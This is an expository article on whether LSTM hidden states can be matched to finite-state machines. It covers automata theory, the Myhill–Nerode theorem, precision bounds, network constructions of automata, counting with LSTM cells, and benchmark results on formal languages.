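# Matching the Hidden States of LSTM Networks to Finite-State Machines

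## How an LSTM summarises a prefix, and what a finite-state summary is

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, is one of the best-known kinds. A finite automaton is an older and far simpler device that also reads a string one symbol at a time. At any moment it is in one state from a short, fixed list, and the combination of that state and the next symbol determines which state follows.

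An LSTM and a finite-state machine both discard information as they read a string. After either has processed the first part of the string (the prefix), the prefix affects its later behaviour only through the resulting vector or state. Matching an LSTM to a finite-state machine means finding a short list of states that can stand in for the vectors. An LSTM with 100 units carries 200 numbers between steps, and looking at them does not show what the network has kept of the string. But if all the vectors that occur fall into, for example, five groups whose members behave alike, a diagram of five states and the transitions between them describes every answer the network will give.

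### The vector that a recurrent network carries

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, define a recurrent network as a function $R$ that takes the current input vector $x_t$ and the previous state vector $h_{t-1}$ and returns a new state vector:

$$h_t = R(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

The computation starts from a fixed vector $h_0$, often all zeros. The network reads each symbol as a vector, for instance a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position assigned to that symbol and 0s elsewhere. To classify strings, the network also needs an output function $y$ that maps the state to 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). A language here is a set of strings, and the network recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and no others. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) gives the same definition in four parts: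 an alphabet, an update function, an initial state and an acceptance function. Language models, which predict the next symbol, instead define probability distributions over strings, so Svete and Cotterell (2023) compare them with probabilistic automata in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*.

The network keeps only a state vector, not a copy of the prefix. If two different prefixes lead to exactly the same vector, the same symbols fed in after each will produce the same states and outputs. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, use this fact as their criterion for treating two prefixes as one state.

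In the simplest recurrent network, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1988, the update is $h_t = \tanh(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1} + b)$. Training sets the weight matrices $W$ and $U$ and the bias vector $b$, and the function tanh squashes every component into the range from −1 to 1. Each step recomputes the whole vector, and such networks are hard to train on long strings, where something near the beginning may matter much later. The LSTM adds a second vector, the cell $c$, and three gates that control what happens to it. In the form that Weiss and colleagues give, the equations are:

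$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W^f x_t + U^f h_{t-1} + b^f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W^i x_t + U^i h_{t-1} + b^i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W^o x_t + U^o h_{t-1} + b^o) && \text{(output gate)}\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W^c x_t + U^c h_{t-1} + b^c) && \text{(candidate)}\\
c_t &= f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde{c}_t && \text{(new cell)}\\
h_t &= o_t \circ g(c_t) && \text{(new output vector)}
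\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\circ$ means multiplication component by component, and $g$ is either tanh or the identity. The forget gate multiplies the old cell, so it sets what fraction of each stored number is kept. The input gate sets how much of the candidate, a value computed from the current symbol and the previous output vector, goes into the cell. The output gate scales what appears in $h_t$, which is the input to the output function $y$ and is also used to compute the gates at the next step.

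At the extreme settings $f=1$ and $i=0$, a component of the cell keeps its value however many symbols are read. With $f=0$ and $i=1$, the candidate replaces the old value, much as in Elman's network. With both at 1, the candidate is added to the old value, and with both at 0, the component returns to zero. Every component has its own gates, so one can keep its value while another resets. Because the gates depend on $h_{t-1}$ as well as on the current symbol, the same symbol can have different effects after different prefixes.

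The hidden state of an LSTM is the pair $(h, c)$. The output vector $h$ alone does not determine the next step, because the new cell depends on the old one. Suppose the output gate for some component is shut after two different prefixes. That component of $h$ is then 0 in both cases, but the cell may hold 0.9 in one and −0.9 in the other, and the difference will appear in $h$ when a later symbol opens the gate. An analysis of $h$ alone would wrongly treat the two prefixes as alike. Below, $s$ stands for the pair, and $s_w$ for the pair that the LSTM reaches after the prefix $w$.

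### Finite automata

The standard definition of the finite automaton goes back to Rabin and Scott (1959), in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*. They picture a black box with a typewriter keyboard: someone types in a question, presses a button to mark its end, and a light shows "yes" or "no". What goes on inside does not matter so long as the box has only finitely many internal states. In current notation a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, consists of

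- a finite set $Q$ of states,
- a finite alphabet $\Sigma$,
- a transition function $\delta$ that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol,
- a start state $q_0$, and
- a set $F$ of accepting states.

The transition function extends from single symbols to whole strings by applying it to one symbol at a time. The empty string leaves the state unchanged, and $\delta(q, wa) = \delta(\delta(q, w), a)$ for a string $w$ followed by a symbol $a$. The automaton accepts $w$ if $\delta(q_0, w)$ lies in $F$. The regular languages are those that some DFA accepts.

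That extension does not require $Q$ to be finite. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) uses this to cover automata and recurrent networks with one definition. A "sequential machine" has a set of states of any kind, a start state, a transition function and an output function. A DFA is a sequential machine with finitely many states and outputs 0 and 1, and a recurrent recogniser is one whose states are vectors. A network and an automaton are therefore machines of the same type, and the only real difference between them is how many states they have and what those states are made of.

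A recurring example in this field is the set of strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. An automaton needs only two states to recognise it, Even and Odd. It starts in Even, which is also the only accepting state. A 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it. On the string 1011, the automaton moves to Odd, stays in Odd, moves to Even and ends in Odd, so it correctly rejects the string, which has three 1s. The state records only the parity of the number of 1s. It doesn't record the string's length, the positions of the 1s or their exact number, because once the parity is known, none of these can affect a later answer.

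### Equivalent prefixes and the Myhill–Nerode theorem

That last remark is the basis of a precise test for how much of a prefix a machine has to keep. For a language $L$, two prefixes $u$ and $v$ are equivalent if, for every string $z$ (including the empty one), $uz$ belongs to $L$ exactly when $vz$ does.

For the even-number-of-1s language, two prefixes are equivalent if their counts of 1s are both even or both odd, because appending the same $z$ adds the same number of 1s to each and the totals still have the same parity. If one count is even and the other odd, the empty continuation separates the prefixes, because only one of them is in the language. There are therefore two classes, and the automaton has two states.

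Those two numbers agree by the Myhill–Nerode theorem. A finite automaton accepts $L$ if and only if the equivalent prefixes of $L$ form finitely many classes, and the number of classes is the smallest number of states such an automaton can have. For one direction of the proof, suppose a DFA with $r$ states accepts $L$. Prefixes that lead it to the same state have the same future, so they are equivalent, and there are at most $r$ classes. Conversely, if there are finitely many classes, they can serve as the states of a DFA that accepts $L$. It starts in the class of the empty string, moves from the class of $u$ to the class of $ua$ on the symbol $a$, and accepts in the classes whose members belong to $L$. The transitions are well defined because equivalent prefixes stay equivalent when both receive the same symbol. This DFA is the minimal automaton, and any other automaton of that size for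 $L$ is the same machine with different names for its states.

Rabin and Scott give two theorems, one credited to John Myhill and one that simplifies a theorem by Anil Nerode. Myhill's version compares strings in every context, with symbols added on both the left and the right, and an automaton with $r$ states can then give rise to as many as $r^r$ classes. Nerode's version adds symbols only on the right, and of the two, only it yields the smallest machine. It is also the natural version for recurrent networks, because they receive new symbols only at the end.

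In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) draw a two-state automaton for the strings made of "ab" repeated any number of times, and send every illegal move to a special "undefined" state. Under the definition above, this counts as a third state, because the prefixes that have already broken the pattern form their own class, from which no continuation leads back into the language. An automaton for this language has to track whether it expects an a, expects a b, or has already seen an error.

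Some languages have no finite automaton. Rabin and Scott's example is the set of strings with some number of 0s, then a 1, then the same number of 0s. No two of the prefixes 0, 00, 000 and so on are equivalent, because a 1 followed by $n$ 0s completes the prefix with $n$ 0s and none of the others. Each of these prefixes is therefore in its own class, and an automaton would need infinitely many states to keep them apart.

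A finite-state summary is a rule that sorts all prefixes into finitely many classes and keeps only the class. Not every such rule can run as a machine. For example, suppose a rule sorts binary prefixes by whether they have at most five symbols. Prefixes of four and five symbols are in the same class, but adding one symbol to each puts them in different classes, so the current class isn't enough to compute the next one. To run as a machine, the rule must keep two prefixes in the same class whenever the same symbol is added to both, a property that Rabin and Scott call right invariance. The class must also determine whether the prefix is accepted. Any DFA gives a sorting with both properties. *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (Kleene, 1951) had already stated that the state of a finite automaton preserves only which of a finite number of mutually exclusive classes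 the past falls into.

### Two things that people mean by a match

Someone who claims that a network "is" a certain automaton may have either of two things in mind.

The weaker claim is output agreement, which means that for every string $w$, the network accepts $w$ exactly when the automaton does. This can hold even if their internal workings have nothing in common.

The stronger claim is a state match. It requires a map $m$ that assigns an automaton state to each reachable hidden state (each one that some prefix produces), subject to three conditions:

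$$
\begin{aligned}
m(s_{\text{start}}) &= q_0\\
m(\text{update}(s, a)) &= \delta(m(s), a) && \text{for every reachable } s \text{ and symbol } a\\
y(s) = 1 &\iff m(s) \in F && \text{for every reachable } s
\end{aligned}
$$

The middle condition matters most. It requires that letting the network take a step and then translating the result into an automaton state gives the same state as translating first and then letting the automaton take the step. Algebraists call such a map a homomorphism. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) defines an automaton homomorphism between machines with states and transitions but no start or accepting states, so a state match adds the conditions on the start and on the outputs.

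A state match implies output agreement, by induction on the length of the string. The start states correspond. If the network's state after $w$ corresponds to the automaton's state after $w$, then by the middle condition their states after $wa$ also correspond, for any symbol $a$. The states therefore correspond after every string, so by the last condition the network and the automaton always give the same answer. The main reason to want a state match, and not just a long run of correct answers, is that three conditions on single steps guarantee agreement on strings of every length.

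A one-unit LSTM for the even-number-of-1s language makes the definition concrete. Let the input $x_t$ be the symbol itself, 0 or 1, hold the output gate and the candidate at 1, take tanh for $g$, and set

$$i_t = \sigma(20x_t - 40h_{t-1} - 10), \qquad f_t = \sigma(30 - 20x_t - 20h_{t-1}).$$

The network accepts when $h$ is below 0.4. If one rounds the gates to 0 or 1, the cell takes only two values, 0 and 1, with $h$ equal to 0 and to $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$ respectively. There are four possible steps:

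| Symbol | Cell before | Forget gate | Input gate | Cell after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (Even) | 1 | 0 | 0 (Even) |
| 0 | 1 (Odd) | 1 | 0 | 1 (Odd) |
| 1 | 0 (Even) | 1 | 1 | 1 (Odd) |
| 1 | 1 (Odd) | 0 | 0 | 0 (Even) |

The LSTM keeps its cell value when it reads a 0 and switches it between 0 and 1 when it reads a 1. The map that sends cell value 0 to Even and 1 to Odd meets all three conditions, and checking the four rows is enough to prove that this rounded LSTM answers correctly on every string.

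Without the rounding, the gates approach 0 and 1 but never reach them. After the prefix 11 the cell holds about 0.0053, where the rounded version has 0, and after 1111 it holds about 0.0051. The start state and the states after 11 and 1111 are therefore three different hidden states, but all belong to Even. This is normal, because hidden states can differ in ways that don't affect any future answer, and the map $m$ may send many of them to one automaton state. But each hidden state determines all future answers, so it cannot stand for two automaton states.

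Van Rossem and Saxe found the same redundancy in a network that learned the task. They trained a recurrent network with 100 units on every binary string of up to ten symbols, and its error also fell to zero on much longer strings, tested up to length 10,000. To see what it had learned, they treated each hidden vector as a state and counted vectors within a small distance of each other as the same state. Early in training, the states formed a tree that kept the training strings apart. States then merged until the automaton became finite, and at that point the network's answers became correct at every length tested. For all 103,460 pairs of representations that merged, the correct answers agreed under every continuation. But many pairs that could have merged never did, especially those from short prefixes, and the finished automaton had far more than two states. John Hopcroft's standard algorithm,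 which merges states that no continuation can distinguish, reduced it to the two-state machine.

Conversely, output agreement does not always imply a state match. An automaton that counts 1s modulo 4 and accepts at 0 and 2 accepts the strings with an even number of 1s, so it agrees in output with the rounded LSTM above. But no state match exists, because the LSTM is in the same hidden state after no 1s and after two, and $m$ would have to send that state to both 0 and 2. For the minimal automaton, output agreement does imply a state match. If two prefixes lead the network to the same hidden state, its outputs agree on every continuation, so the prefixes are equivalent and the minimal automaton puts them in the same state. The map is therefore well defined.

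In theory, then, a network whose outputs agree with a minimal automaton's on every string also matches its states. In practice, we can only test some strings, and a network can be right on all of those while its internal states drift on longer ones. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, report that networks trained to behave like DFAs could get worse on long strings, and they attribute the decline to instability in how the networks represent the automaton's states. In the small LSTM above, the values near 0 and the values near 1 have to stay apart after any number of steps, and a test on short strings cannot establish that. The argument for minimal automata shows that $m$ exists, but $m$ could still be very complicated. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, therefore ask for a *simple*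 decoding function from network states to the states of the minimal automaton, which is a stricter requirement and a more useful one for understanding the network.

### Where the question came from, and why anyone wants a match

The theory of finite automata began partly as a theory of neural networks. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described idealised nerve cells that either fire or stay quiet at each tick of a clock. A cell fires if, one tick earlier, enough of its excitatory inputs fired and none of its inhibitory inputs did. Kleene took up their model at the RAND Corporation in the summer of 1951, found their treatment of nets with loops obscure, and worked out his own. A net with $m$ inner cells has $2^m$ possible internal states, so it is already a finite automaton and does not need to be matched to one. Kleene showed that these nets can detect the patterns built from simple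 ones by choice, succession and repetition, which are now written as regular expressions, and no others. He also showed that nets of McCulloch–Pitts cells can do whatever any other finite automaton can. Marvin Minsky worked on the same subject in the 1950s, and Merrill and Tsilivis cite a 1956 work of his alongside Kleene's on the partly neural origin of automata theory.

Around 1990 the direction reversed. Networks now had continuous values and learned from examples, so researchers asked whether an automaton had formed in them without anyone building it in. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained Elman's network to predict the next symbol in strings from a small finite-state grammar and found that it could become a perfect recogniser for the grammar. When they clustered its hidden vectors, they found that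 the vectors carried information about the whole path through the grammar so far, to the extent that the path mattered for prediction. They gave a fuller account in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland, 1989). In 1992 C. Lee Giles and colleagues extracted automata from trained networks of a related type, which multiply components of the state by components of the input, where Elman's network adds them.

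Matching a network to an automaton gives people a description they can work with. Merrill and Tsilivis mention that it could help explain a model's decisions and debug the inputs on which it fails, and that comparing automata from different points in training could show how a network's strategy changes. An automaton is a small graph, so one can search it, for instance for the shortest string that leads to an unwanted state. Marzouk hopes for something like a compiler, which would turn a network's weights into a symbolic program that existing software-checking tools could handle.

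The largest gain is that questions about infinitely many strings can be answered by checking finitely many. Rabin and Scott imagine someone who receives an automaton as a gift and suspects a practical joke, a machine that rejects every string. If the automaton has $r$ states, that person only has to test the strings shorter than $r$ symbols, because an automaton that accepts any string accepts one that short. A path that reads $r$ or more symbols must visit some state twice, and cutting out the loop between the two visits leaves a shorter string with the same outcome. The same reasoning shows that if two automata with $r$ and $r'$ states differ on any string, they differ on one shorter than $r \times r'$ symbols. For a pair of two-state automata over 0 and 1, testing the 15 strings of up to three symbols is therefore enough to determine whether they agree on all strings.

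The network itself comes with no such bound, and Marzouk proves that for one general class of recurrent language models, no algorithm can decide equivalence with a probabilistic automaton. A guarantee about the automaton applies to the network only to the extent that the two match. LSTMs call for particular caution because a cell component whose forget and input gates both stay at 1 can keep adding to its value for as long as the string lasts. Merrill and Tsilivis warn that a DFA extracted from an LSTM may be a finite-state approximation of something more complex.

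## Deciding whether a finite-state match can exist

Theory can partly settle whether a finite automaton could match a recurrent network without examining the network itself. The answer depends on the assumed precision of the numbers the network stores. A recurrent network with unlimited precision can do things that no finite automaton can, but one that uses a fixed number of bits per number is always a finite automaton, though usually one far too large to draw or search. Real LSTMs have fixed precision, so the useful question is whether a *small* automaton matches them, which depends mostly on the task.

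### Unlimited precision, fixed precision and noise

In 1992 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a simple recurrent network can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. As Weiss and colleagues explain, the proof makes two strong assumptions, that the network can keep computing for any length of time after it has read the whole input, and that its state has infinite precision. With infinite precision, a single number can store a stack of any number of binary digits. To push a 0, the network replaces the stored value $g$ by $g/4 + 1/4$, which moves all the older digits two binary places to the right. For these idealised networks, no algorithm could decide in general whether a finite match exists, because no algorithm can decide whether a given Turing machine accepts a regular language.

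Neither assumption holds for the networks people train. These networks usually take one step per symbol, and Weiss and colleagues estimate that a 32-bit number can hold only about 15 pushes of a 0. Adding an external memory makes little difference. *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2022) points out that a neural Turing machine, a network that reads and writes a separate memory tape, is no more powerful than a finite automaton at finite precision, because its tape does not grow with the input.

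At fixed precision, a state of $D$ numbers with $k$ bits each can take at most $2^{kD}$ values, so the network is an automaton with at most that many states, as *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* notes. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) also proves the converse for simple recurrent networks, so at finite precision they recognise exactly the regular languages.

The bound on the number of states is too large to be useful in practice. An LSTM with 50 units carries 100 numbers between steps, and at 32 bits each they allow up to $2^{3200}$ states, a number with 964 digits. A state match always exists, since every bit pattern can be treated as its own automaton state, but it explains nothing. It doesn't help with testing either, because by Rabin and Scott's bound, comparing such a machine with a two-state automaton could require strings of nearly $2^{3201}$ symbols. Svete and Cotterell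 suggest viewing the network as a very compact description of an enormous automaton whose transitions all share the same weights.

Noise can also limit a network to finitely many usable states. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed in the 1990s that even an arbitrarily small amount of noise in the state reduces analogue networks to the power of finite automata, if the state stays within a bounded region and the network must answer correctly with a probability safely above one half. Roughly, noise makes neighbouring states indistinguishable, so a bounded region can hold only finitely many distinguishable states. This is closer to a useful result than counting bits, because it concerns differences that the network can rely on. But the number of states can still be huge when the noise is small, and LSTMs may not meet the boundedness condition because their cell values can grow.

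### Turning an automaton into a network

The opposite direction is easier: given any finite automaton, one can write down a recurrent network that runs it. Marvin Minsky published a construction in 1954, and Svete and Cotterell restate it in current notation. It uses threshold units, which output 1 if their total input is above 0 and otherwise output 0. Each pair of an automaton state and a symbol has its own unit, and exactly one unit is on at any time, namely the one for the current state and the symbol that led there. At each step:

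- the recurrent weights add 1 to every pair that the automaton could enter next from its current state, whatever the next symbol turns out to be;
- the input weights add 1 to every pair that the symbol just read could lead to, from any state;
- the bias subtracts 1 from every unit.

Only a unit that receives both additions ends above 0. Because the automaton is deterministic, there is exactly one such unit. For the two-state automaton that tracks whether the number of 1s is even or odd, the network has four units. When it is in Odd and reads a 1, the sums are:

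| Unit | From current state (Odd) | From symbol (1) | Bias | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, reached by 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Even, reached by 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Odd, reached by 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd, reached by 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Since the totals are only ever −1, 0 or 1, a unit that outputs $\max(0, x)$ works as well as a threshold unit. An LSTM can also run the construction, because suitable gate settings make it work like Elman's network. Its smooth activation functions never reach their limits in exact arithmetic, so the weights have to be large. In *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, Merrill (2019) proves that a simple tanh network can run any finite automaton in the limit where the weights grow without bound.

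For every regular language, there is an LSTM that can recognize it, so the remaining question is how many units the LSTM needs. Minsky's construction needs $|\Sigma||Q|$ units for an automaton with $|Q|$ states and $|\Sigma|$ symbols. *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (2024) traces the improvements. A. K. Dewdney reduced the number to the order of $|\Sigma||Q|^{3/4}$ in 1977, and Piotr Indyk reduced it to the order of $|\Sigma|\sqrt{|Q|}$ in 1995. For 10,000 states and two symbols, these formulas give 20,000, 2,000 and 200 units, ignoring constant factors.

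Indyk's bound is also the best possible for worst-case automata. The network has to compute the transitions as well as give each state a different code, and an automaton's transition table can be arbitrary. A network with $D$ units has about $D^2$ recurrent weights, so a rough parameter count suggests that $D$ must grow like the square root of the table's size. Giving the states different codes would alone take far fewer units, since $D$ threshold units have $2^D$ joint settings and 14 of them are enough for 10,000 states.

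Even this saving can disappear when the automaton assigns probabilities to the next symbol. Svete and Cotterell prove that for some families of probabilistic automata the number of units must grow in proportion to the number of states, which makes Minsky's construction optimal up to a constant factor. The transitions are no harder than before, but each state can have its own unrelated distribution, and the network has to produce all of these distributions from its hidden vector through one shared output matrix. If the distributions are related, so that the matrix listing them has low rank, a smaller network may be enough.

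These results are about what some choice of weights can do. Svete and Cotterell think trained language models are unlikely to use Minsky's mechanism, because such models tend to spread information over many units. A trained LSTM therefore probably doesn't have one unit per automaton state.

### Bounded brackets: many states in a small network

The worst-case bounds are pessimistic for languages with regular structure. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) studies strings of nested brackets with $k$ types of bracket and at most $m$ open at any time. Each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. This language is a simplified picture of syntax, where people nest clauses but rarely go more than three levels deep. Without the depth limit, the language has infinitely many classes of equivalent prefixes, so no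 finite automaton can recognize it.

What matters about a prefix is the list of brackets still open. With 10 types and depth 5, the number of possible lists is

$$1 + 10 + 10^2 + 10^3 + 10^4 + 10^5 = 111{,}111,$$

and a recogniser needs one more state for prefixes that have already broken a rule. Hewitt and colleagues show that an LSTM with $3m\lceil \log_2 k \rceil - m$ units can generate the language, which here means 55 units. By "generate" they mean that at every step the network gives at least some fixed probability to each permitted next symbol and less than that to every other symbol.

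Their LSTM treats the cell as a row of $m$ slots and fills them from one end:

- On an opening bracket, the candidate offers the bracket's code to all the slots, but the input gate is open only at the first empty one. The forget gate stays at 1, so the older contents remain.
- On a closing bracket, the forget gate goes to 0 at the last filled slot and erases it.
- The output gate lets through only the last filled slot, so $h$ shows which bracket has to close next, while the cell $c$ holds the whole list.

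The size formula follows from how the slots store a bracket's type. Ten types need four binary digits. Each slot stores this code and its complement, which takes eight units. With the code alone, a weighted sum that detects 0011 would also respond to 0111, which has a 1 everywhere 0011 does. Each slot also has three units that correct the scale of the output, for a total of 11 units per slot and 55 for five slots.

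No other design could do fundamentally better, whatever its update rule. The memory must distinguish all $k^m$ lists of full length, and $d$ numbers of $p$ bits have only $2^{dp}$ settings, so $d$ must be at least $m\log_2 k / p$. At fixed precision, this minimum grows as the depth $m$ times the logarithm of the number of types $k$, while the number of automaton states grows exponentially with depth.

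Training can find such solutions, at least for this language. Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs of exactly the size their formula gives, with 2 to 128 bracket types and depths of 3 and 5, and tested them on strings up to twice as long as any in training. After 20 million training symbols, the error in predicting the right closing bracket was below $10^{-4}$ in every configuration. With 128 types and depth 5, the language has about 34 billion full-depth lists, and the network has 100 units. For the larger languages, training covered only a small fraction of the possible lists, so the networks cannot have learned the automaton's states one by one.

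The size of the finite automaton for the brackets complicates the idea of a match. A network that always predicted correctly would match the automaton exactly, but nobody can read a diagram with 111,111 states, and "a stack with five slots" describes the same behaviour in a few words. A large automaton can mean that a network's behaviour is complicated, or that a list of states is the wrong way to describe it.

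### How an LSTM counts

Counting is a more serious obstacle because it can rule out a finite automaton in principle. The usual example is the language $a^n b^n$, some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. As with Rabin and Scott's example, the prefixes a, aa, aaa and so on all belong to different classes.

An LSTM can recognise this language with one cell component as a counter. It holds the component's forget and input gates at 1, so the update becomes

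$$c_t = c_{t-1} + \tilde{c}_t,$$

and it sets the candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ to +1 on an a and to −1 on a b. On the string aaabbb the cell goes through 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Other components record whether a b has appeared yet, so that the network can reject any string in which an a follows a b. It accepts if the string has reached its b's, is still in order, and the counter stands at 0.

Weiss and colleagues show that simple tanh networks and gated recurrent units (GRUs, a popular simplification of the LSTM) cannot count in this way. A tanh network could count in very small steps between −1 and 1, but the function flattens near the ends of that range, and larger counts crowd together there. A GRU has a single gate $z$ where the LSTM has separate forget and input gates:

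$$h_t = z_t \circ h_{t-1} + (1-z_t) \circ \tilde{h}_t$$

A GRU's new state is a weighted average of its old state and the candidate, so it cannot keep the whole of the old value and add something to it. Some LSTM variants also lack this ability because they set the input gate to one minus the forget gate.

Weiss and colleagues describe their LSTM as having finite precision, but a network with a fixed number of bits is a finite automaton, which can't count without limit. Merrill resolves this apparent contradiction with a slightly weaker assumption, that each number may use on the order of $\log n$ bits on a string of length $n$, which is enough to store a count but far too little to store the string. With real 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, so a perfect counter would stop there. The matching automaton would be finite, with more than 33 million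 states.

Merrill's analysis multiplies all of a network's weights by a factor that grows to infinity, so every gate becomes fully open or fully closed. A tanh network with $k$ units then has at most $2^k$ states. Each component of a GRU's state can only be −1, 0 or 1, so a saturated GRU is finite-state too. Each component of an LSTM's cell, however, can reach any whole number from $-n$ to $n$ after $n$ steps, so $k$ components together have on the order of $n^k$ settings. Saturated LSTMs are therefore strictly more powerful than finite automata, but they cannot recognise strings that consist of a word, a marker and the same word reversed, because that requires a number of states that grows exponentially with length. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) adds that a saturated LSTM can test whether a counter is below a threshold such as 5, whereas classical counter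 machines only test for zero.

Trained LSTMs use imperfect counters. Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with 10 units on $a^n b^n$ up to $n = 100$. The LSTM worked up to $n = 256$ and then began to accept strings with an extra b. Plots of its cell showed components that rose on the a's and fell on the b's. Its errors came from gates that were not fully open. If each a adds 0.99 and each b subtracts 0.98, the count is off by a whole unit after 100 pairs. The GRU had no clear counter and failed within the training range, accepting an extra b once $n$ passed 38.

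Merrill's own experiment makes the contrast look less absolute. He trained a tanh network, a GRU and an LSTM, each with only two hidden units, to predict the next symbol in strings of the form $a^n b^n c$. Training used $n$ up to 1,000, and testing used $n$ between 2,000 and 2,200. The tanh network reached 100% accuracy, and the GRU and LSTM each reached 99.9%. When he added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the state at each step, the LSTM stayed at 99.9%, while the tanh network fell to 49.9% and the GRU to 53.9%. A network that no longer held the count and predicted c throughout the b's would score about 50%.

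Tanh networks and GRUs can count over a long range if nothing disturbs them. Merrill suspects that Weiss and colleagues' GRU did worse because they trained it only to accept or reject whole strings, which gives much less feedback than predicting every symbol. The theoretical division between the architectures seems to describe which solutions are stable more than which solutions a network can find. Stable solutions may be the relevant ones in practice, since *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) reports that the gates of LSTMs trained on natural language cluster tightly around discrete values.

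An LSTM that counts is a poor candidate for automaton extraction. An automaton that accepts $a^n b^n$ up to $n = N$ and rejects everything else needs $2N + 2$ states, so its size grows with the range it covers. For $N = 256$, where Weiss and colleagues' LSTM began to fail, it needs 514 states. An automaton built from short strings would be small and look correct, but it would fail on longer ones.

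### What training finds

The constructions show that some setting of the weights works, but not whether training will find it. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on this with FLaRe, a benchmark of 18 languages, seven of them regular. Butoi and colleagues trained networks to accept or reject strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 500. Half of the negative examples began as random strings. The other half were correct strings with a few random edits, so that the networks couldn't succeed by noticing superficial differences.

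They report two figures for each language. One is the average over ten runs in which the validation strings, used to decide when to stop training, were as short as the training strings. The other is the best of 40 runs with validation strings of up to 80 symbols. Here are the LSTM's results on five of the regular languages, next to the size of each minimal automaton:

| Language | States needed | Average accuracy | Best run |
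|---|---|---|---|
| Odd number of 1s | 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| First symbol is 1 | 3 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| "01" repeated | 3 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| First and last symbols equal | 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Brackets, 2 types, depth 3 | 16 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

An LSTM only has to store one bit and keep it unchanged to decide whether a string starts with a 1, but the average run misclassified 6% of the test strings. On the task of recognizing strings with an odd number of 1s, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.20 across runs, so some runs must have done much worse than the average. A trained LSTM may therefore fail to match the automaton for its task even when the automaton is tiny and other runs of the same training procedure classify every test string correctly.

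Butoi and colleagues label the best-run figures "expressivity", which is a little misleading because a best run below 1.00 does not show that an LSTM cannot represent the language. An LSTM for the bracket language certainly exists, and in the same experiments the best simple recurrent network scored 1.00 on it. In another regular language, each string lists moves around a five-position circle and then gives the final position. No architecture scored above 0.93 on this language. The remaining errors were on strings in the right format with the wrong final digit, and larger models did not fix them.

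The bracket results also look worse than those of Hewitt and colleagues, whose LSTMs made almost no errors on harder versions of the language, but the tasks differed. Hewitt and colleagues trained their LSTMs to predict each next symbol and measured only whether the networks closed brackets correctly, while a recogniser has to detect any error anywhere in the string. Butoi and colleagues tried adding next-symbol prediction to the training objective, but it did not help consistently.

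### Newer recurrent models

Many recent recurrent language models, including state-space models such as Mamba, use a linear update between states, $S_t = A(x_t)S_{t-1} + b(x_t)$, because hardware can compute it for many positions in parallel. However, *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, nonlinear recurrent networks can solve problems that linear ones cannot. Which automata a linear model can run depends on the matrix $A$. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) places S4 and Mamba among the models too limited for the hardest finite-state tasks, and DeltaNet and RWKV-7 among the more capable ones. A linear model can run the even-or-odd automaton with $h_t = 1 - h_{t-1}$ on a 1 and $h_t = h_{t-1}$ on a 0, but the first rule multiplies the old state by −1, and many models allow only positive multipliers. *Unlocking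 State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves that without a negative or complex eigenvalue such models cannot solve this task at every length. If $A$ is a product of suitable matrices with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, they can recognise every regular language. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) notes that the impossibility proof assumes exact multiplication, and constructs a model with only non-negative eigenvalues that uses rounding to tell even lengths from odd ones.

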